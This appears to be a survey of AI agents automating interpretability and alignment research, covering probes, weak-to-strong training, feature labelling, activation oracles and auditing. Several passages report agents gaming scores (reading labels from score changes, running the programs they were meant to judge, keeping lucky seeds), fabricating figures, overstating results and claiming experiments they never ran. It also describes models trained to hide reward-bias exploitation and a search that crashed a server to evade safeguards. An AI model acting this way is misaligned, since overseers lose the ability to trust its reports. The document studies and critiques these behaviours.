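Google DeepMind ran a much larger search for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. Starting from a simple probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The weighted test error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, which the team counts as about half of the possible improvement. The researchers' own best designs reached 2.50% and 2.64%, too close to AlphaEvolve's result to tell which is better.

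The automated search matched good human designs on this task but did not clearly beat them. Before running the larger search, the team had to build the scoring system, try a small search, find out why its results did not hold up on other data, and fix the problem. When the same system searched for prompts that evade safeguards, it learned to write prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring program counted a missing answer as a success.

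Agents can also run many standard interpretability experiments fairly reliably. Wang, Fang and colleagues had Mechanist, Claude Code and AI Scientist test the 16 published claims without access to the papers or their code. The human experts rated Mechanist's work at 92.2% for carrying out the experiments and 83.3% for designing them. Across the four areas they rated, Claude Code scored roughly 9% to 13% lower than Mechanist, and AI Scientist 31% to 38% lower. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and misplaced files.

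Mechanist had a library of 32 interpretability methods, with working code and advice on common failures. When one experiment required a particular steering method, Mechanist used it, while Claude Code substituted another. But extra tools do not always help. Barez and colleagues cite work in which activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) gave agents no clear benefit.

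### Nine agents and one training problem

The most detailed measurements of agents running a whole research loop come from two Anthropic studies. In both, the agents had to train a model to score better. Neither study is interpretability research, because the agents did not have to explain what happens inside the model.

In the April 2026 study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn the task well despite them. The score is the performance gap recovered:

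PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if every label had been correct. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, so both were small enough for each training run to take less than two hours.

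Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model fees and computing. Each had its own workspace, and they shared results and code through a forum.

The agents' advantage was mainly their better result. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in its August study. That is nearly as much as the agents cost. The comparison is uneven because the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

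The agents made much more progress as a group when each started with a different, vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas. Requiring a strict sequence of steps made the agents perform worse, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested their ideas in small experiments.

The methods transferred only partly to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Another reached 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

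The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked.
- Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct label.
- Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.

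Wen and colleagues predicted none of these. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents could submit an unlimited number of times, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test. The results on maths and coding are better evidence that the leading method works.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) had stronger safeguards. It gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small open models. For each kind, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200.

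Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They never saw the test examples. A second model read their code before training, and one more benchmark was kept hidden from them.

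| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The best-scoring methods also improved behaviour on all ten hidden benchmarks, but the check for lost abilities was rather weak. Every reported method made its model worse at following detailed instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points, and the test was too small for these drops to count as significant.

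For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the ideas of six researchers. That difference overstates the agents' lead because the 85% averages the best method from each run, after more than a hundred attempts, while the 20% averages all the human ideas, which the researchers could not test or revise. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

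The agents surpassed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, ranging from almost immediately to 14.5 hours. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero and passed the ability check, the average was 8.6 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, plus GPU time. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so adding an expert's idea did not help on these problems, which already had a large literature. Human research still contributed a lot, because all the agents began by reading that literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique.

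Cheating was less common than in April, or at least less successful. A monitor detected it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and only one of those 39 reached the top three for its failure. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

The agents also did better on a production model this time. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. It tried over 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from simulated conversations designed to provoke the same ten failures, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

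### What a fixed score makes possible

With a score, an agent can find out whether an experiment worked without waiting for a person, so it can try many bad ideas. If 149 of its 150 methods fail, it can still use the score to identify the one that works, and the only loss is the fees and GPU time spent on the others.

The same process also picks out lucky measurements. Suppose 150 methods are all useless and the score has random errors with a standard deviation of three points. The best-scoring one will still appear about eight points better than the starting point. The AlphaEvolve team thinks that much of its early progress was this kind of noise, and began averaging over several random seeds. Separate test data and varied benchmarks also help. When Chen and colleagues' agents used only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

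Some interpretability tasks have a usable score:

| Task | Possible score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Building a probe | Errors on labelled examples | Cases unlike the examples |
| Improving an SAE on artificial data | Match with the known features | Whether real models have similar features |
| Finding a circuit | How well the circuit reproduces the model's output | What each component does |
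| Finding a feature for a concept | Activation and steering on prepared texts | Other things the feature responds to |

Tan and colleagues used the last kind of score in SAEScientist-Bench. No such score exists for explaining an unfamiliar behaviour in a real model, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Researchers could reward an agent for finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, but the 2022 GPT-2 study showed that a circuit can do this well and still be incomplete. An agent can still write and run each experiment quickly in this kind of work, but a person has to read the result before deciding on the next one.

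### When hardware becomes the limit

How much time an agent saves on one experiment depends on how long the code takes to run. Suppose that a researcher needs three hours to write the code and an agent needs five minutes:

| Running time | Total with a researcher | Total with an agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3 h 20 min | 25 min | 8× |
| 2 hours | 5 h | 2 h 5 min | 2.4× |
| 24 hours | 27 h | 24 h 5 min | 1.1× |

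These figures hold only if the code works, and HYVE's code sometimes didn't. But even perfect code would barely change the last row. In the 20-minute case, the GPU is already busy 80% of the time, so a second agent sharing it could increase the number of experiments by at most a quarter.

The SAE project came close to this limit. Claude spent most of its time waiting for code to run on the GPU, and at 20 minutes per SAE, one GPU can train at most 72 a day. Testing on real language models is much more expensive. The researcher estimates that properly testing one design change can easily cost over $1,000 in compute, because the benchmark is noisy and each design needs several training runs. At $4 an hour, an agent running non-stop for a week costs $672 in fees. If it proposed 50 changes in that time, testing them all at that price would cost at least $50,000.

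Short runs also made the August study possible. The agents tried about 160 methods per failure, using roughly 80 GPU-hours of training. If each method had needed a day of training, the same search would have taken 3,840 GPU-hours, or 32 days on five GPUs. Chen and colleagues expect long runs to become a problem, because some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days.

Better ideas can reduce the need for compute. Google DeepMind's probes had to work on very long inputs, and training on such inputs took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The probe AlphaEvolve designed was trained only on short inputs and had an error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the probe trained on long inputs.

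A company with thousands of GPUs can also run many slow experiments at once, as long as none depends on another's results. An independent researcher who pays $1,000 per test gains much less from an agent that can write 50 tests in a week.

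## Can agents tell what a result means?

Agents can now do much of the routine reading in interpretability. They label features, group them and test simple causal hypotheses for a few cents to a few dollars per task. They are less reliable at judging whether a description explains what a model did, and tools that put activations into words have helped them less than researchers hoped.

### What an attribution graph shows

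An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the next token a model writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They made each one in four stages:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, keeping the attention patterns from the original run.
2. Add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
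3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, and remove those that matter little.
4. Read the texts that activate each remaining feature, and group features with related meanings and similar roles into supernodes.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the finished graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" then combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skips Texas operates alongside this path. To check the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

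Software did the first three stages and people did the fourth. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that each graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues were a little more optimistic, estimating that a practised reader could spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and see the overall picture in one or two hours, though follow-up experiments could take longer. Much of that time went on reading example texts and separating features that look alike. For example, some "capital" features recognise the word, while others push the model to name a capital city.

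"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" roughly estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Studying the graphs for longer would not have explained many of the others. Nobody can interpret an error node, and a graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the method copies the attention patterns from the model. If the decisive step is in an error node or in the choice of what to attend to, the researcher needs a better method.

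### Labelling features automatically

Language models have since taken over much of the fourth stage, starting with the labels. Bills and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 2023, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use a version of it:

1. Collect texts that activate the feature, and mark how strongly it responds to each token.
2. Give them to a language model, the explainer, which writes a label.
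3. Give the label and the unmarked texts to a second model, the simulator, which predicts the activation on each token.
4. Score the label by the correlation between predicted and real activations.
5. Repeat with several candidate labels and keep the best.

If a is the real activation on a token and p the predicted one, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are averages. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the truth score 0. Here is an invented example with six tokens and two candidate labels:

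| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "cities in Texas" | Predicted from "cities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Austin | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Houston | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Chicago | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Cities in Texas" scores 90 / √(62 × 150), or 0.93, and "cities" scores 0.88. The scores are close because Chicago is the only example that fits one label but not the other. Without Chicago, the two labels would tie, so a good score means little if the texts contain no close alternatives.

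Even the better label describes only what activates the feature. Suppose the feature raises the logit of "Austin" by 2, lowers those of "Dallas" and "Houston" by 1 each, and doesn't change that of "Sacramento". It would then help the model name the capital of Texas. A simulator given the label "cities in Texas" would predict equal increases for the three Texan cities, and the correlation between those predictions and the real effects would be zero.

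Arora and colleagues therefore write separate labels for a feature's causes and its effects. For a feature with activation m, an input token represented by the vector x_i and a possible next token j, they calculate

input attribution = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution = m × ∂logit_j/∂m.

Input attribution estimates how much each prompt token contributed to a feature's activation, and output contribution estimates how much the feature contributed to each possible answer. In the experiments, the features are a model's own MLP neurons, which are sorted into groups before labelling.

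On questions like the Dallas one, ADAG's automated labels for eight groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B predicted inputs about as well as human labels did (an average correlation of 0.774, against 0.779) and predicted outputs better (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison probably favors the automated labels, because ADAG kept the best-scoring of several candidates, while a human label such as "state" reads like a short name for a diagram. ADAG also did clearly worse than the human label on the inputs of the "say Austin" group (0.437 against 0.665).

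Both formulas use gradients, so they only estimate what would happen if someone changed the feature. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports a more direct check, in which 45,596 experiments swapped the features for one entity with those for another. The labelled groups steered the model as predicted in all four factual domains.

### Grouping features into steps

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automates the grouping as well. Its pipeline uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups in a final pass. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

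Another test used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model read the description of a group and tried to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 83% of the time for automated groups about as large as the human ones, and 67% of the time for human groups. This shows that the automated groups are coherent, but not that they are the steps the model being studied used. For example, a group of features about rivers is easy to recognise whether or not rivers affect the answer.

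A test with 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one is more informative. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely. But the researchers knew which step to look for.

The pipeline did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another finding the last digit. A label such as "numbers" would fit both paths and so hide the mechanism. Patel and colleagues point out that their pipeline ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt, and which features affect which others. People use all of this when they read a graph.

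The researchers also tried an open-ended search. Annotating 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours at the usual rate, while the pipeline's fees come to about $50. GPT-5.4 rated the annotated graphs for interest on criteria the researchers had written, but the researchers still reviewed ten themselves and chose two worth presenting. In one, the prompt was about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

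### Putting activations into words

Other methods, such as activation oracles, describe activations directly without using features. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It receives the activations at reserved positions in its prompt, followed by a question in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on several kinds of question about a model's activations, then tested them on auditing tasks such as uncovering secret knowledge.

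An activation oracle may base its answer on the text near an activation rather than on the activation's deeper content. Much of its training consists of predicting nearby words, so it can reconstruct that text and paraphrase it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and attributes many apparent successes to it. The paper also reports that oracles gave answers too vague to test and confidently made up details when researchers pressed for them. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026), four oracles guessed a model's secret word correctly on 17% to 65% of samples, and an ordinary oracle gives no estimate of its own confidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a useful check, in which researchers give the oracle activations from the same words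 preceded by different contexts. If the answers stay the same, the oracle is probably only reading the words.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in words without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation h and another to rebuild h from the description alone. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The NLAs they evaluated captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

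A description can help rebuild an activation without being true in every detail. One natural language autoencoder (NLA), run on a text about Korean historical records, named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes more than specifics, and to trust claims that recur across neighbouring tokens more than claims that appear once. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since reduced the number of false claims. They also found that long training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks.

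NLAs helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

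### A test on naturally occurring behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools help an agent work out why a model did something, using behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, misread a function called randomNum(max, min) and stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

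A pipeline called CHIVE found thousands of such cases. It sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most from real chatbot conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged behaviour that looked odd. The same model then investigated each case by making roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, for about $1.90 per case. For up to four edits per case, Karvonen and colleagues made a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out edits in between. After further filtering, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

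A second agent then read the original conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could not run the edit. In some conditions, it could make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
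| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any agent, and two made Gemini perform worse. The result was the same when the agents studied Qwen3-8B and with more or fewer tool calls. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings but did not succeed.

The tools did affect the agents' answers. Opus changed its answer on 8% to 16% of claims, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

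The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had not asked for. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's description mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had picked one from memory. The agent without the NLA noticed where the name appeared in the prompt and answered correctly.

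Most of the behaviours in the test were simple, and some edits may have had effects that nobody could predict without trying them. The agents also could not use patching or steering, because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore does not apply to interpretability as a whole, but it does apply to the common practice of using activation-reading tools, as Anthropic does in its published safety assessments. If an assessment reports that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", readers will infer that the model would not have bypassed permissions otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that such causal claims are only suggestive evidence.

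Defenders reply that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Lindsey and colleagues expect coming up with hypotheses to become the hardest step as models grow more capable. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause, including the Russian answers. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people writing the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped the models. A researcher with three plausible guesses still has to find out which is right, but the tools failed to help with that in the main test.

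### Why planted behaviours give better results

Agents with NLAs have done better at auditing models with a planted flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training included invented research about 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, and it had learned to act on 47 of them while hiding its motive. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the Haiku model knew it was exploiting these biases.

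Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the training data. They would ask for a recipe, notice the chocolate, and find descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA was not always necessary either, because agents that could search only the data from the first training stage found the invented research almost immediately.

*AuditBench* (2026) covers many more cases, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. According to Anthropic's summary, the most effective tools overall used a second model to generate varied prompts, without looking at activations. Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easier targets. Agents often failed to use accurate evidence that a tool had found, because they called the tool too rarely, could not separate the signal from the noise or drew the wrong conclusion.

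Planted behaviours may suit these tools because narrow training leaves traces that look out of place. If a model is hiding the word "tree", an agent can look for a concept that is active even though the prompt never mentions it. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt, so nothing looked out of place. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues cite evidence that common ways of planting behaviours make interpretability unrealistically easy. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues also warn that an apparent gain from a tool may reflect something the agent could have learned by questioning the model.

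These results are consistent if activation-reading tools are good for revealing something hidden but poor for choosing between causes that are already visible. An auditor looking for a secret objective may therefore benefit from an NLA even though Karvonen's agents did not. The size of the benefit depends on whether real hidden objectives leave traces as clear as planted ones do, and nobody has a collection of real ones to test.

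### When agents read too much into a result

Agents also misread their own experiments, usually in the hopeful direction. Goodfire describes three forms of this from its work with research agents in 2025:

- **Shortcuts:** an agent that could not download a dataset drew a figure showing the trend it expected to find.
- **Selective reporting:** an agent's write-up emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. Another called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", although answering "yes" to every question scores 0.67 when half the answers are yes.
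- **Mistaking bugs for breakthroughs:** an agent made an error that produced 100% accuracy and accepted the result.

Goodfire's remedy is a critic, a second agent that looks for errors and flaws in the method. It can review the finished experiment, interrupt the first agent when it tries a shortcut, or answer a researcher's questions during the work. Using a different model as the critic can help. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in Claude Sonnet 4's code by reading the session log.

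A critic should be best at catching errors that are visible in the first agent's work, such as invented data or a result that contradicts the conclusion. Goodfire gives no figures for how many of these errors a critic catches or how often it raises false alarms. A critic may also share the first agent's assumptions. If both assume that a feature's most activating texts show its function, neither will test what the feature causes.

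### What would count as an explanation?

Deciding what a result means is fairly routine once someone has chosen the test that settles it. Agents can label a feature if the goal is to predict its activations, and they can find which part of a prompt causes an error if they can edit the prompt and count how often the error occurs. People should still check samples of this work, since agents in SAEScientist-Bench sometimes dismissed measurements that contradicted their conclusions.

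Choosing the test requires a view of what the explanation is for. Gemma's randomNum error could have three correct explanations:

| Question | Form of the answer | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| What in the prompt caused it? | The names "max" and "min" | A user who wants to avoid the error |
| How did the model compute it? | A circuit that links the names to a range | A researcher studying how models read code |
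| Why did the model learn to do this? | Examples in the training data | A developer who wants to prevent it |

CHIVE answers only the first question. An agent could work on any of them, but the data do not determine which one matters.

People also had to decide what was worth explaining. Screening for unexpected behaviour took Karvonen and colleagues more manual effort than any other step in CHIVE. With written criteria alone, the model kept flagging dull or similar cases, so the researchers reviewed its choices over many rounds and assembled 185 examples of what they wanted. They then filtered out vague explanations, which also required them to decide how specific a cause has to be.

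The level of detail in an analysis can matter as much as the question being studied. Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes. For a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When they suppressed those features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". An automated labeller could easily have labelled the features "rabbit". The researchers made the discovery because they looked at where the features were active, which Patel's pipeline ignores, and recognised that this contradicted what they had expected to find.

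## How can an agent's finding be checked?

Interpretability has no general equivalent of a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code on an input and compares the result with the right answer. Researchers usually don't know the true mechanism, so they have nothing to compare an explanation with. Two explanations can also differ in wording or level of detail and both be right. Researchers therefore rely on partial checks, and a wrong explanation can pass any of them.

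### Why a perfect score is not proof

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by working out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combining the two results. It could also work out whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

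To test whether a network uses a given algorithm, researchers match each of the algorithm's intermediate results to some neurons. They change an intermediate result, make the matching change to the neurons, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the XOR network. Both passed perfectly, and each did so when matched to several different sets of neurons. They also found many circuits that reproduced the network's outputs without error, and more than one consistent interpretation of the same circuit.

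Large models may have fewer rival explanations because their components have to serve many tasks at once, but nobody can list all the rivals to check. Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. It matters more to an auditor looking for a hidden motive, because two explanations can make the same predictions on every tested input but different predictions on others.

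### Scoring an agent against the experts

One substitute for the right answer is an explanation that experts have already published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent six circuits from the literature:

| Task | Groups found by experts | Components | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 6 | 18 heads | GPT-2 small |
| Name completion | 7 | 14 heads | Pythia-160M |
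| Acronyms | 3 | 8 heads | GPT-2 small |
| Choosing a later year | 2 | 4 MLPs and 8 heads | GPT-2 small |
| Colours of objects | 3 | 27 heads | GPT-2 medium |
| Which object is in which box | 4 | 64 heads | LLaMA-7B |

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and received 20 prompts for each task and the list of components. It studied one component at a time. In each round it analysed the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and chose experiments to tell them apart. It could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, on the given prompts or new ones it wrote. Claude then sorted the components into groups with a shared function. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the experts' descriptions, and the agent got credit for each correct match.

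Over three runs per circuit, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 each time it analysed a component. Its results were close to the experts' but rarely matched them perfectly. But a much simpler system did about as well. In that system, Claude received a fixed set of measurements on ten prompts and wrote each description in a single pass. So either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the score did not measure what they added.

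Haklay and colleagues then found that some of the published explanations were doubtful. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the team checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may still fit the head's role in the original study, but an agent could lose marks for rightly questioning it.

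The experts' account of the box task looks weaker still. The original study described 40 of the heads as fetching the right object. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples and found that only 12 attended most strongly to the right object in more than half of them. One head attended most strongly to it in just 2%. With seven boxes in a prompt, a head that picks the right object 30% of the time could still help the model, but "fetches the right object" is a poor description of it.

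Comparing final answers also leaves out how the agent reached them. When the agent studied one of GPT-2's Name Mover heads, it replaced the people in the sentences with companies and reported that the head no longer responded. The single-pass system could not have run this test. In the same report, the agent stated that the head carries positional information rather than the identity of a name, which conflicts with the 2022 finding that these heads copy names. The judge only had to pick the closest of six published descriptions, so it could overlook both the extra finding and the mistake.

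### When the agent already knows the answer

An agent can also match a published result by remembering it. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the 2022 GPT-2 circuit without running any experiments. It gave the layer and number of all three Name Movers and all four heads that direct their attention away from the repeated name. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

Claude did not mention in its reports that it recognised the task, and it wrote most of its descriptions without the original paper's terms. It also made mistakes, although it could recite the answer when asked. A researcher who read only the reports would probably have concluded that Claude had worked everything out from the data.

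To see how much Claude relied on its memory, the team corrupted the results of its experiments:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

The scores of both systems fell sharply once α passed 0.7. Claude's score should hardly have changed if it were only reciting, so the experiments clearly mattered. Below 0.7 the scores barely moved, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head's readout gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.6, "Mary" drops to about 0.36 and a random word gets about 0.54. The random word changes from prompt to prompt, while the right name still stands out. Claude may have recovered the pattern this way, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

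Leaving famous circuits out of a benchmark, as Khan and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem. The literature covers a small number of familiar circuits, so an agent that knows the usual kinds of attention head can often guess well without any data. Claude, for example, said it did not know the published result for the box task, but it guessed a broadly similar algorithm.

### Swapping heads that do the same job

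Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no expert answer. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved:

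distance = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. After measuring every pair of heads on 40 examples, the team scored each grouping by its average silhouette,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here a is a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means the groups are tight and well separated.

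| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groupings scored higher than random ones in all five circuits, which suggests that the test measures something real. In four of the five, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the experts'. The agent's results varied a lot between runs, and its best grouping for the acronym circuit scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts'. A researcher could use the test to choose among several runs.

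The test doesn't check an agent's descriptions of the groups, so an agent that sorts the heads correctly gets the same score even if every description is wrong. An agent that repeats a published grouping also scores as well as one that discovers it. The test covers only attention heads, and it can't reveal differences that appear only outside the 40 examples. If backup heads make up for a damaged head, swapping that head may change little even when its replacement does a different job. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

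### Rerunning the whole study

A reviewer can also check whether an agent did the work it reported. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes research agents that claimed to have run ablation studies (experiments that switch off components) when their code contained none. Other agents claimed causal evidence after running checks that changed nothing in the model. In a 2025 conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan gives the example of an agent that "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on the list the agent had started with.

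A reader of the report alone would miss such errors, so the group built an agent that inspects and reruns the work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe the full system, also called MechEvalAgent. It runs on Claude Code and needs the study's plan, code and report, with a guide to the code. It then works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions:

| Check | Main question | Method |
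|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the plan, code, results and conclusions agree? | Compare them with one another |
| Reproducibility | Does the code run, and does a fresh attempt give the same results? | Rerun the code, then repeat the study without seeing the report |
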